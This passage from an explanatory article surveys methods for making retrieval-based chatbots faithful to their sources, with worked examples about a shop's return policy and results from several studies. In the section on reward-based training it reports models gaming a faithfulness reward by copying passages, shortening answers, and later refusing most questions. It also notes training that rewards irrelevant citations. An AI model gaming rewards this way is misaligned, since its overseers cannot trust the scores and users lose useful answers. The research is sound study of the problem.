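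Fluent wording gives readers little reason to check. Liu and colleagues describe an answer crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet. But according to the cited NASA page, researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. Somebody who asks what the telescope has discovered is unlikely to spot the difference. Similarly, a customer who has to ask about the return period doesn't know enough to recognize "40 days" as wrong.

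*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent language and the presence of citations strongly influenced how people judged a model's answers, and could hide factual errors. Its participants were a small, specialized group from one institution, so the result may not apply to shoppers.

A much larger study, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. It collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared two answers from AI systems with web search. In roughly 800 of the conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win (coefficient 0.29, where zero would mean no association), as were answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear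 effect. The analysis is correlational, so answers with many citations may have won for other reasons, such as covering the topic more fully.

Experts seem less easily impressed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 choices by 102 researchers who could open the cited papers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider mix of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a smaller dataset, experts also marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. The questions were scientific and the readers had training and time, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to expertise.

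These preferences matter because developers train models on them. If users reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one, training on their votes teaches a model to look well sourced even when its citations don't support its claims. Replacing the users with language models may not help. Hou and colleagues tested four model judges, which couldn't open the sources but favored varied citations three to four times as strongly as the human experts did.

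### Whether the trade-off is a law

Users seem to like newer systems' answers almost as much when the systems have access to sources. In 2025, Miroyan and colleagues entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general chat contest, with and without web search, and hid the citations so that they couldn't sway the vote. Users preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, a difference that could easily be chance, and judged 245 comparisons a tie. The version with search did better on factual questions. It did slightly worse on tasks such as editing text, though the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the other version used lists and headings more often. In a separate contest for questions that called for search, the version without it lost to search-equipped rivals by 126 votes to 90.

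Equal votes make a large loss of fluency from search unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one, because overall preference also reflects accuracy, length and layout. Annotators on MTRAG likewise gave the best 2024 models nearly full marks for naturalness when they answered from passages. Much of the direct evidence for a trade-off comes from PaLM and T5, and the newer tests by Signé and colleagues used only small open models. Some researchers now aim to remove the trade-off, as in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025).

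Only the inequality holds in general, and it doesn't determine the size of the loss, which can be zero. The measured trade-offs came from particular conditions, such as a short input, hidden messages, a wrong page copied faithfully, or citations added after the reply was written. A better model or design reduced several of them. A system that is already doing as well as it can still has to trade some fluency for keeping to the source, or the reverse, when the two conflict, and the conflict is sharpest when the user wants something the source doesn't contain.

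In the headphones example, the search therefore matters as much as the wording. If the search returns both rules, they fully support "Yes, but you have 14 days instead of 30." If it returns only the rule for opened headphones, the passage does not support "instead of 30", and the model must either leave out the comparison that makes the reply natural or take the number from its own earlier message.

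## Methods that control how closely a reply follows its source

A model that has both return rules in its input can still write "30 days" for opened headphones, because it saw so many 30-day rules in training. Developers can make this less likely by changing how the system picks tokens or by training the model to follow its source. They can also block some tokens, which makes certain errors impossible.

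### Amplifying what the source changes

Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token, once with the source in its input and once without. Tokens that become more probable when the model reads the source get an extra boost, and those that become less probable get a penalty. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, define the new probability of a token as

P_new(yₜ) ∝ P(yₜ | E, X, C) × [P(yₜ | E, X, C) / P(yₜ | X, C)]^α

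Here E is the source, X is the latest message and C is the conversation history. Each probability also depends on the tokens already written, and ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. When α is 0, the formula gives ordinary decoding. The logarithm of the ratio is pointwise mutual information, which Li, Galley and colleagues used in 2016 to avoid bland replies.

Suppose that without the policy the model gives "14" a probability of 0.25 and "30" a probability of 0.60, and that with the policy these become 0.45 and 0.50. A system that picks the most probable token would still write "30". But adding the policy multiplied the probability of "14" by 1.8 and that of "30" by 0.83. With α = 1, the new values are 0.45 × 1.8 = 0.81 and 0.50 × 0.83 ≈ 0.42, or about 0.65 and 0.34 after rescaling, so the system writes "14".

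One test replaced the true answer in each document with a random name or other item, so a model could score only by following the document. LLaMA-30B, a Meta model from 2023, gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. Context-aware decoding also raised the model's news summaries from 76.8 to 87.8 on an automatic measure of factual consistency.

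The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5, a Google model trained further to follow instructions. Its larger version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered documents and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's earlier training on the same questions. Current assistants have also been trained to follow instructions, so a shop would probably see gains closer to FLAN-T5's than to LLaMA's.

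Context-aware decoding also encourages copying. Suppose that adding the policy to the prompt lowers the probability that the reply begins with "Yes" from 40% to 30% and raises the probability of "Opened" from 1% to 20%. Ordinary decoding still favors "Yes", but context-aware decoding with α = 1 makes "Opened" about 18 times as likely as "Yes", and the system starts to recite the policy. The words that make a reply conversational rarely come from the source, so the formula tends to make them less likely.

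It also amplifies whatever the search returned. If that is only the rule for unopened headphones, "30" gets the boost.

### Blending predictions with and without the source

Collaborative Decoding, the method proposed in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, uses the same two predictions but mixes some of the model's own wording back in:

P_new(yₜ) ∝ P(yₜ | E, X, C)^w × P(yₜ | X, C)^(1 − w)

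The weight w is between 0 and 1. Context-aware decoding fits the same formula with w = 1 + α, so the two methods move in opposite directions from ordinary decoding. With the probabilities from the last example, the results are:

| Method | Weight w | "14" | "30" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Blend | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Context-aware, α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
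| Context-aware, α = 1 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

Blending alone makes the wrong number more likely here. Collaborative Decoding has two safeguards against this. The first is to recalculate the weight for every token:

w = δc_E / (c₀ + δc_E)

c_E and c₀ measure the model's confidence with and without the source. Each is the square root of the highest token probability divided by the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The factor δ starts at 3 and grows as the two predictions diverge. If the model is equally confident with and without the source, w is 0.75 when the predictions agree and at most about 0.9 when they conflict. For the headphones, w is about 0.75, so this safeguard doesn't help.

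The second safeguard reranks the four most probable tokens. The blended probability makes up 40% of a token's new score. The other 60% depends on how closely the token resembles some token in the source and how strongly the model attends to the source when producing it. In the researchers' example, this corrects the length of Michael Jordan's basketball career from "14 seasons" to "15 seasons". It could also restore the "14" in the return policy, but not reliably if the passages include both rules, because "30" would then match a source token too.

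The researchers tested the method on FaithDial, a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023:

| Decoding method | Judged faithful | Creativity | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most probable token) | 86.9 | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| Top-k sampling | 75.3 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Context-aware | 90.4 | 21.7 | 29.2 |
| Collaborative | 90.8 | 29.9 | 35.6 |

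Top-k sampling picks at random among the k most probable tokens, with k set to 50 here. It gives more varied but less faithful replies than greedy decoding, while context-aware decoding gives more faithful but less varied ones. Collaborative Decoding is as faithful as context-aware decoding and about as creative as greedy decoding, with more varied words.

The creativity score is a weak basis for the claim in the paper's title. It comes from a formula, not from a reader:

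creativity = coverage / √density

Coverage is the share of the reply's words that belong to runs of words shared with the source. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of those runs, divided by the number of words in the reply, so long copied runs lower the score. With the 14-day sentence as the source, the formula gives strange results:

| Reply | Coverage | Density | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
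| "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days" | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0.35 |
| "Yes, but you have 14 days instead of 30" | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Days 14 within returned be may headphones opened" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The copied sentence scores slightly higher than the natural reply, and the same sentence backwards scores highest, so a high score can't establish that a reply is expressive. The measure may still detect heavy copying when used to compare similar replies, which would explain the low score for context-aware decoding.

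The human ratings are better evidence. Five annotators compared replies to 200 FaithDial messages. They chose Collaborative Decoding 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding for naturalness and 1.25 times as often for creativity. They also found it more faithful than the alternatives.

Collaborative Decoding seems to improve on greedy decoding, but it still involves a trade-off between creativity and faithfulness. When the researchers removed the reranking step, creativity rose from 29.9 to 33.9 and judged faithfulness fell from 90.8 to 85.5. In Aksitov and colleagues' terms, the method reaches a higher contour, but a developer who adjusts it still moves along that contour.

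Results for other models were less striking. With Mistral-7B, Collaborative Decoding lowered creativity to 38.7, from 41.3 under greedy decoding. With Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model, it raised faithfulness by only 0.7 points over greedy decoding's 91.9. Even top-k sampling scored 91.6 with that model, so there was little trade-off between faithfulness and creativity left to reduce. Every test also gave the model the correct passage, which a real search often fails to find.

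### Correcting the training conversations

Training can make a model follow its source without having to run the model twice for every token. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) addressed unsupported replies in training conversations. In the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, one speaker has access to Wikipedia, and by the paper's count only 20.9% of that speaker's replies were faithful to the passage. Trained workers edited 84.7% of that speaker's replies in 5,649 of the conversations.

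The workers had to remove unsupported claims and paraphrase the passage instead of copying it. If the passage didn't answer the question, they had to say so in the reply and offer something relevant from the passage. In one conversation, the original answer to "Do you surf?" was that the speaker loved it. A worker changed this to an explanation that a bot can't surf, followed by a description of how surfers ride a wave. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were judged faithful.

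The researchers trained T5 on each version of the conversations and had people judge 200 replies from each model. The quality ratings run from 1 to 4:

| Training | Replies with hallucinations | Cooperativeness | Abstractiveness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| Corrected conversations | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| Corrected, with contrastive loss | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

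Hallucination here means content that the passage doesn't support. Better data made the replies more faithful to the passage, but also more engaging and less like copies of it, so the original model had much room to improve in both faithfulness and quality. The size of the quality gain is uncertain because raters scored quality only for replies they had found faithful, so each model's average covers a different set of replies.

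The contrastive loss in the last row teaches the model to separate good replies from bad ones:

L = −log [exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x)]

Here c is a vector for the conversation and passage, x⁺ is the vector of the faithful reply, and the sum covers that reply and up to eight unfaithful ones. The researchers made many of the unfaithful replies by changing a name or a verb in the passage and having a model write from the altered version. In the shop example, they could change the product in the policy and generate a reply from that. If the faithful reply's dot product is 2 and a single unfaithful reply's is 1, the loss is about 0.31. If training lowers the unfaithful reply's dot product to 0, the loss falls to about 0.13.

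Training on the corrected data also made the model more likely to acknowledge when it couldn't answer a question. T5 with the contrastive loss responded appropriately to 83.2% of 200 unanswerable questions, compared with 33.3% for a version trained on the original conversations with a different method for filtering out bad examples.

About a fifth of the best model's replies still contained hallucinations, compared with 5.6% of the checked training replies. The benefits also weakened on unfamiliar conversations. On TopicalChat, a dataset where both speakers share knowledge, training on FaithDial instead of TopicalChat cut hallucinated replies from 71.4% to 41.0%, but it also lowered engagingness from 2.56 to 2.20 and cooperativeness from 3.53 to 3.07. A shop that wants faithful and engaging replies would probably need corrected examples from its own customer chats.

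### Rewarding faithfulness, and what models learn from the reward

Editing replies by hand is slow. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A natural score for faithfulness is the share of a reply's sentences that the passages support, but models can raise that score without getting better at writing supported sentences.

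Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express the problem as

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The reward is R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a, where ρ is the share of sentences copied from the passages, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support. In one set of human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones lacked support. At these rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences gets a reward of about 0.92. If it copies 90%, the reward rises to 0.97, even though 12.2% of its self-written sentences still lack support.

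Models do exploit this. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on ambiguous factual questions with GRPO, a standard method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried two common defenses. A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior, and a copy penalty subtracts points for copying:

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Average length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct-answer score |
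|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

A sentence is empty if the question alone supports it, such as "You asked about returning headphones." With plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers shrank to 14 words, mostly copied, and far fewer of them were correct. The copy penalty stopped the copying, but the model then declined nearly two-thirds of the questions, and the reward did not reflect any of these failures.

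GRPO also gives every sentence in an answer the same credit, based on the whole answer's score. It therefore makes copied or empty sentences more likely when they appear in high-scoring answers, and well-supported original sentences less likely when they appear in low-scoring ones.

The researchers' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence generated for the same question. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported self-written sentences rose by 46%. Two language-model judges rated the full answers about as highly as those of the untrained models and higher than those from every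 other training method.

This reward suits long explanations better than return policies because it gives no credit for copied sentences. A reply that copied "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days" from the policy would receive no reward, even if the customer found it useful. A shop that wants replies to use the exact wording in case of a dispute would have to exempt quotations.

#### Rewarding dependence on the evidence

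Another approach uses the comparison behind context-aware decoding as a training reward. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, calculate how probable the model finds its own answer with all the documents, then again after removing the supporting document that matters most:

reward = [log P(Y | all documents) − log P(Y | documents without d\*)] / √T

Here d\* is the removed document and T is the length of the answer in tokens. Rewards below a threshold count as zero. If the policy raises the probability of "14" from 0.25 to 0.90, that token contributes log(0.90/0.25) ≈ 1.28, while a word like "you" contributes almost nothing.

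Dividing by √T matters because the contributions add up over the answer. Without it, the model quickly learned to write repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length. Dividing by T instead kept the length fixed and slowed learning.

The reward improved faithfulness in most comparisons. On a test designed to prevent models from answering from memory, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that reasoned before answering scored 89.5 after this training, compared with 85.9 after training on correct answers alone. A smaller model without reasoning scored 76.6 with either reward.

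A model can also earn this reward by faithfully repeating a document that is wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore multiply the reward by a correctness score, so an incorrect answer earns nothing. This works in training, where the developers have an answer key, but it gives the model no way to recognize an outdated policy page after training.

#### Rewarding the steps before the answer

Rewards for the final answer also do not measure the reasoning that leads to it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to alternate between searching and reasoning, and checked whether each piece of reasoning made proper use of the latest search results. Search-R1, a model rewarded only for correct final answers, passed this check 56% of the time on questions that require several facts. Such a model might retrieve the 14-day rule but then reason from the usual 30 days.

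In one study, adding rewards for faithful steps improved the model's use of retrieved information by about 14% and also raised its accuracy. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) similarly found that training small reasoning models on final answers alone made unfaithful reasoning more common, even when the answers were correct, and that rewarding individual steps reduced it. Both studies relied partly on language models to judge faithfulness.

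### Guaranteeing that a quotation is exact

All of these methods change probabilities, so a wrong number can still get through. Constrained Hybrid Decoding, the bracketed-quotation method of Signé and colleagues, makes it impossible for a marked quotation to differ from the source. It works in five steps:

1. The opening bracket switches the system into quotation mode.
2. Before each token, the system looks up which tokens follow the words quoted so far anywhere in the passages. It uses a suffix tree, an index of every possible ending of a text.
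3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Only the closing bracket remains available as an alternative.
4. The model picks among the permitted tokens according to their rescaled probabilities.
5. The closing bracket ends quotation mode, and the model writes freely again.

The model can't end its reply inside a quotation, and if the passage runs out, the system closes the bracket automatically.

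Suppose the model has written "Yes, the policy says [Opened headphones may be returned within". It gives "30" a probability of 0.50, "14" a probability of 0.40 and the closing bracket 0.05. In the policy, only "14" follows those words. The system therefore removes every token except "14" and the closing bracket, so the false "30" can't appear even though it was the most probable token. Rescaling the remaining probabilities gives "14" 0.40/0.45 ≈ 0.89 and the bracket 0.11.

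In every test, between 98.1% and 100% of the restricted quotations were exact. When the models wrote their quotations freely, the lowest figure was 37.1%, for Mistral-Nemo on medical questions that called for reworded answers. In an example about a change to the hiring of air traffic controllers, a free quotation reads "anyone in the general public", although the source has only "anyone". The few inexact restricted quotations seem to come from tokens that combine the opening bracket with a letter, such as "[S", which the system doesn't recognize as the start of a quotation.

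Exact quotations didn't always lead to better answers. On multiple-choice medical questions, the share of quotations that matched the reference answer rose from 30.9% to 41.5% for Mistral-Nemo and from 33.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 53.3% to 51.4% for Qwen3-4B.

The restriction did little harm to BERTScore or to MAUVE, which estimates how closely a whole set of replies resembles human writing. These are averages over four datasets:

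| Model | BERTScore, free | BERTScore, restricted | MAUVE, free | MAUVE, restricted | Time, free | Time, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.681 | 0.678 | 1.3 s | 2.8 s |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.708 | 0.718 | 0.678 | 0.766 | 1.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.589 | 1.3 s | 2.9 s |

The delay depends heavily on how much text the system has to index. With sources of about five tokens, there was almost no delay. On questions about aviation and space, adding four irrelevant passages to the correct one increased the restricted system's time from about 0.8 seconds to more than 4 seconds. A shop with a short, stable policy could probably prepare much of the index in advance.

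### Guaranteeing a whole reply with a grammar

The bracket method controls only the quoted words. *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft system that controls the entire reply. The system works from structured data, such as calendar entries, instead of passages of text.

The system first turns the user's request into a small program and runs it. For the headphones, the program might look up the return period for an opened pair and get the result 14. The steps of the program and their results form a dataflow graph. Handwritten rules then convert the graph into a grammar, which defines every reply the system may give. The researchers call this conversion dataflow transduction. A simple rule could be:

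You have {number} days to return {product}.

The grammar fills the first slot from the lookup result, and other rules supply different ways to describe the product. It might permit "You have 14 days to return opened headphones" and "You have 14 days to return them", but no sentence with "30".

A language model then chooses among the permitted replies. It builds several candidates at once, token by token, and the system discards any beginning that can't lead to a complete permitted reply. Because the model selects the wording, the people who write the rules can focus on keeping replies true and don't have to handle every detail of English. A rule might allow "I found 2 event on Monday", for example, but the model will normally give a higher probability to a grammatical alternative.

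The team wrote 187 rules in a matter of hours, enough to cover all the reference replies in nearly 10,000 examples of calendar questions. Crowdworkers then judged replies to 297 questions:

| System | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Language model without the grammar | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Language model with the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
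| Reference replies | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

Without the grammar, the model made false statements in nearly a fifth of its replies, even though the correct results were in its input. For example, it wrote "May 3rd" instead of March 3rd. With the grammar, its replies were about as truthful as the reference replies and no less grammatical, so the grammar barely reduced fluency.

The truthfulness figure falls short of 100% mainly because of flaws in the test. Of the reference replies that failed, the researchers attributed nine to bad data, eight to crowdworkers' mistakes and six to tied votes. In a smaller test on bookings and travel information, two of the researchers judged all 100 of the system's replies truthful, compared with 89 for an earlier system.

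The grammar doesn't ensure that a reply is useful. When a user asked for any events during the previous March, the system replied "Looks like it." The reference reply named the event and gave its date and time. The grammar permitted the short reply, which was true, and the language model gave it the highest probability. The random replies had the same weakness, since they were as truthful as the reference replies but less relevant. Developers can fix a case like this by removing the vague reply from the grammar, which is much easier than retraining a model.

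This design would suit a shop that can put its return rules in a table. It would handle questions poorly if no rule covered them, much like a retrieval-based system limited to stored replies, although one rule can cover many products and dates.

### What a guarantee leaves out

Restricting how the model copies does not ensure that it quotes the right text. When four irrelevant passages were added to the aviation and space questions, 98.6% to 100% of the restricted quotations were exact, but they contained the reference answer for only 75% to 87% of questions. The free quotations contained it slightly more often, for 81% to 87% of questions.

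This can easily happen with the headphones policy. If the quotation begins with "Opened", the only number that can follow is 14. But if the model begins one word later, with "headphones may be returned within", the system permits both "14" and "30", because those words occur in both rules. The reply could then be "Yes, [headphones may be returned within 30 days]", which quotes the policy exactly but applies the wrong rule.

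The model can also end a quotation too soon, because it can produce the closing bracket at any point. If the policy read "Headphones may be returned within 30 days unless opened", the model could leave out the last two words. A customer would see the shop's exact wording and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The guarantee doesn't cover words outside the brackets. In "You've missed the deadline, because [opened headphones may be returned within 14 days]", the quotation is exact, but the conclusion is false if the customer bought the headphones last week. The model can also state the return period in its own words without brackets, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

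The grammar closes this gap because it covers every word of the reply, but its guarantee depends on the program that the system wrote for the request. If the system misses the word "opened" and looks up the rule for unopened headphones, "You have 30 days" accurately reports the result of the wrong lookup. Fang and colleagues recommend that replies repeat what the system understood. "You have 30 days to return unopened headphones" answers the same wrong question, but the customer can spot the error.

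None of these methods checks whether the source is right. The paper on Collaborative Decoding offers a proof that every faithful reply is also factual, but the proof assumes the source contains only true statements. If the shop cuts the period to 7 days and forgets to update the page, every method in this section will help the system repeat "14 days".

The shop could prevent some of these failures by requiring each quotation to be a whole sentence. The model then couldn't separate the condition "opened" from its number or drop an exception from the end of a sentence. But the model could still quote the sentence about unopened headphones to a customer who has opened theirs.

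## Experiments with and without retrieval

The most direct way to test whether retrieval reduces false answers is to run the same model with and without it on the same conversations and compare the replies. Researchers have made this comparison since 2021, but most of their experiments also changed something besides retrieval.

### An early test with human raters

Shuster and colleagues took conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia on topics absent from the training data. BART wrote the next reply, first on its own and then with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Researchers from the team's own laboratory rated 100 replies from each system. They judged whether any part of a reply was factually incorrect, whether any part was correct and informative, and whether the reply made them want to continue the conversation:

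| System | Passages | With a false statement | With correct information | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval generated the claim that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it generated the correct birth year, 1977.

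The fall in false statements is much too large to be chance. For BART alone and RAG-Sequence, the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.682 × 0.318/100 + 0.096 × 0.904/100) ≈ 0.055

The fall of 58.6 percentage points therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 48 to 69 points.

Shuster and colleagues also concluded that factuality "does not seem to sacrifice conversational ability". They mention slight drops in engagingness and blame them on some models relying too heavily on the retrieved text. For RAG-Sequence, "slight" is an understatement. Its engagingness was 14.3 points below BART's, and the standard error is

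√(0.855 × 0.145/100 + 0.712 × 0.288/100) ≈ 0.057

The interval for RAG-Sequence's drop in engagingness is about 3 to 26 points, so the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. RAG-Sequence was also the least engaging of the eight retrieval systems, and picking the worst of eight tends to exaggerate a difference. Fusion-in-Decoder with five passages lost 7.5 points, with an interval from a gain of 3 to a loss of 18, so its loss could be due to chance.

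All eight retrieval systems scored below BART alone, by an average of 7.3 points. That looks like a moderate loss, but all eight were compared with the same BART score, so if that score was high by chance, the loss is overstated for every system. Among the eight, the more engaging systems also tended to make more false statements (a correlation of about 0.66).

The raters' affiliation could also have biased their judgments, since they presumably knew what the laboratory hoped to find. They saw a retrieved passage next to each reply, except for replies from BART without retrieval, so they could probably tell which ones came from the baseline. Any bias would more likely favor the retrieval systems, which makes the loss of engagingness a little more believable and the fall in false statements a little less so. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 68% to 10%, because errors such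 as a wrong birth year are easy to recognize.

### Four ways for an error rate to fall

A lower error rate can mean several things. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 100 questions without retrieval and makes 200 claims. Of these, 40 are false, 40 are true but unsupported by the shop's documents, and 120 are true and supported. Retrieval might change any of these numbers:

| Effect of retrieval | Claims | False claims | Share false | Share unsupported | Questions answered |
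|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40% | 100 |
| Corrects 20 false claims | 200 | 20 | 10% | 30% | 100 |
| Replaces the true but unsupported claims with supported ones | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 100 |
| Declines 20 questions | 160 | 20 | 13% | 31% | 80 |
| Adds 100 supported claims | 300 | 40 | 13% | 27% | 100 |

The row on declined questions assumes that the assistant picks them well, so that of the 40 claims it would have made, 20 would have been false and another ten unsupported. Declining these questions prevents 20 false claims but leaves 20 customers without an answer. Adding supported claims lowers the share of false claims by the same amount, but customers still read 40 false claims.

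Counting replies instead of claims reverses the effect of length. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, a reply with two claims has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.95²) of containing a false one, and a reply with four has about a 19% chance. Shuster and colleagues counted replies, so a system that gave more information per reply was at a disadvantage.

### Search in open conversation

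*Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* tested BART with live web search. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021), crowdworkers played a character, chatted with one of two systems, and ticked boxes to describe each of its replies. Each system produced about 750 replies over nearly 100 conversations:

| System | Factually incorrect | Knowledgeable | Consistent | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
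| BART alone | 7.1% | 38.6% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| BART with Bing search | 5.3% | 46.5% | 76.1% | 81.4% |

Here search made replies 11.5 points more engaging, a difference well beyond sampling error. Factually incorrect replies fell from about 54 to 40, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

BART alone made a false statement in 7.1% of replies here but in 68.2% of replies in the other study. The two versions were trained on different conversations, but differences in how the replies were rated probably explain much of the gap. Shuster and colleagues' raters had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, while the crowdworkers were rating in the middle of a chat and may have noticed only errors that contradicted what they already knew.

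A smaller study, *Search-Engine-augmented Dialogue Response Generation with Cheaply Supervised Query Production* (2023), also had people rate replies to 100 test messages. Retrieval made the replies more knowledgeable, but the researchers concluded that their model still had difficulty balancing knowledge with naturalness. They suspected that the model sometimes ignored the conversation when it received good passages.

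#### LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters that learned to look things up before replying. The model drafts a reply without searching, then sends queries to a search tool, up to four in the paper's example, and rewrites the draft to fit the results. When asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, it drafted a claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was largely over before her first solo exhibitions. The search found no support for this, and the final reply instead mentioned Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link.

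Crowdworkers rated the model's replies at 784 turns in conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. This measure, which the researchers call groundedness, rose when they trained the model for general quality and safety, and rose again when they trained it to search. The last step comes closest to testing retrieval, but it also included training on replies that people had researched and corrected, so the second increase can't be attributed to search alone.

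Thoppilan and colleagues also measured informativeness, which is the number of supported replies divided by the number of all replies, not just those that make claims. Comparing the two measures helps detect evasion. If 60 of 100 replies make claims and sources support 30 of them, groundedness is 50% and informativeness is 30%. Replacing 20 of the unsupported replies with "That's a great question!" would raise groundedness to 75% but leave informativeness at 30%.

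Crowdworkers who wrote replies themselves also made well-supported claims more often when they could use the search tool. LaMDA was more informative than people without the tool but far less so than people who had it. LaMDA could also contradict what it had looked up. In one conversation, it correctly told a user, citing a source, that there was no evidence the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon. Three replies later, it wrote that Gagarin had brought back moon rocks.

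### Rare and recent topics

In *WikiChat*, Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested how the benefit of retrieval depends on the topic. Their chatbot retrieves Wikipedia passages about the user's message and summarizes the relevant parts. It also has the language model answer from memory, splits that answer into claims, and checks each claim against Wikipedia. It then writes a reply from the summary and the claims that passed. If it has neither, it tells the user it isn't sure.

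A simulated user discussed 20 topics of each kind with every system. Popular topics were among the most viewed Wikipedia articles, rare topics had fewer than 1,000 views, and recent topics came from early 2023, after the models' training data ended. Crowdworkers then judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim:

| Model | Popular, alone | Popular, WikiChat | Rare, alone | Rare, WikiChat | Recent, alone | Recent, WikiChat |
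|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.9% | 98.8% | 56.0% | 94.6% | 47.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 97.1% | 50.0% | 82.2% | 42.3% | 88.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 83.9% | 95.2% | 21.2% | 87.1% | 17.7% | 90.9% |

With retrieval, GPT-4 gained 4 points on popular topics and 39 on rare ones. A test on popular topics alone would have made retrieval seem to help very little. The results for rare and recent topics are the better guide for something like a small shop's return policy, which is a very rare topic.

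LLaMA, the weakest model, gained the most from retrieval, but GPT-3.5 gained less than GPT-4 on rare and recent topics, despite starting lower. A stronger model needs retrieval less, but it is also better at summarizing passages and checking claims. LLaMA's large gain is consistent with this because the researchers had trained it to imitate the GPT-4 version of WikiChat at each step.

These gains came from fact-checking as well as retrieval. About a third of the claims that the models wrote from memory failed the check, and the researchers call removing these claims WikiChat's main way of reducing hallucination. The measure also favors a chatbot that draws on Wikipedia, because a true claim counts as an error if Wikipedia doesn't contain it.

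WikiChat didn't achieve its scores by saying less. The GPT-4 version made 3.6 claims per reply, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4 alone. Multiplying by the overall error rates gives the average number of unsupported claims per reply:

- GPT-4 alone: 2.5 × 0.339 ≈ 0.85
- WikiChat with GPT-4: 3.6 × 0.027 ≈ 0.10

The absolute number of errors therefore fell along with the rate.

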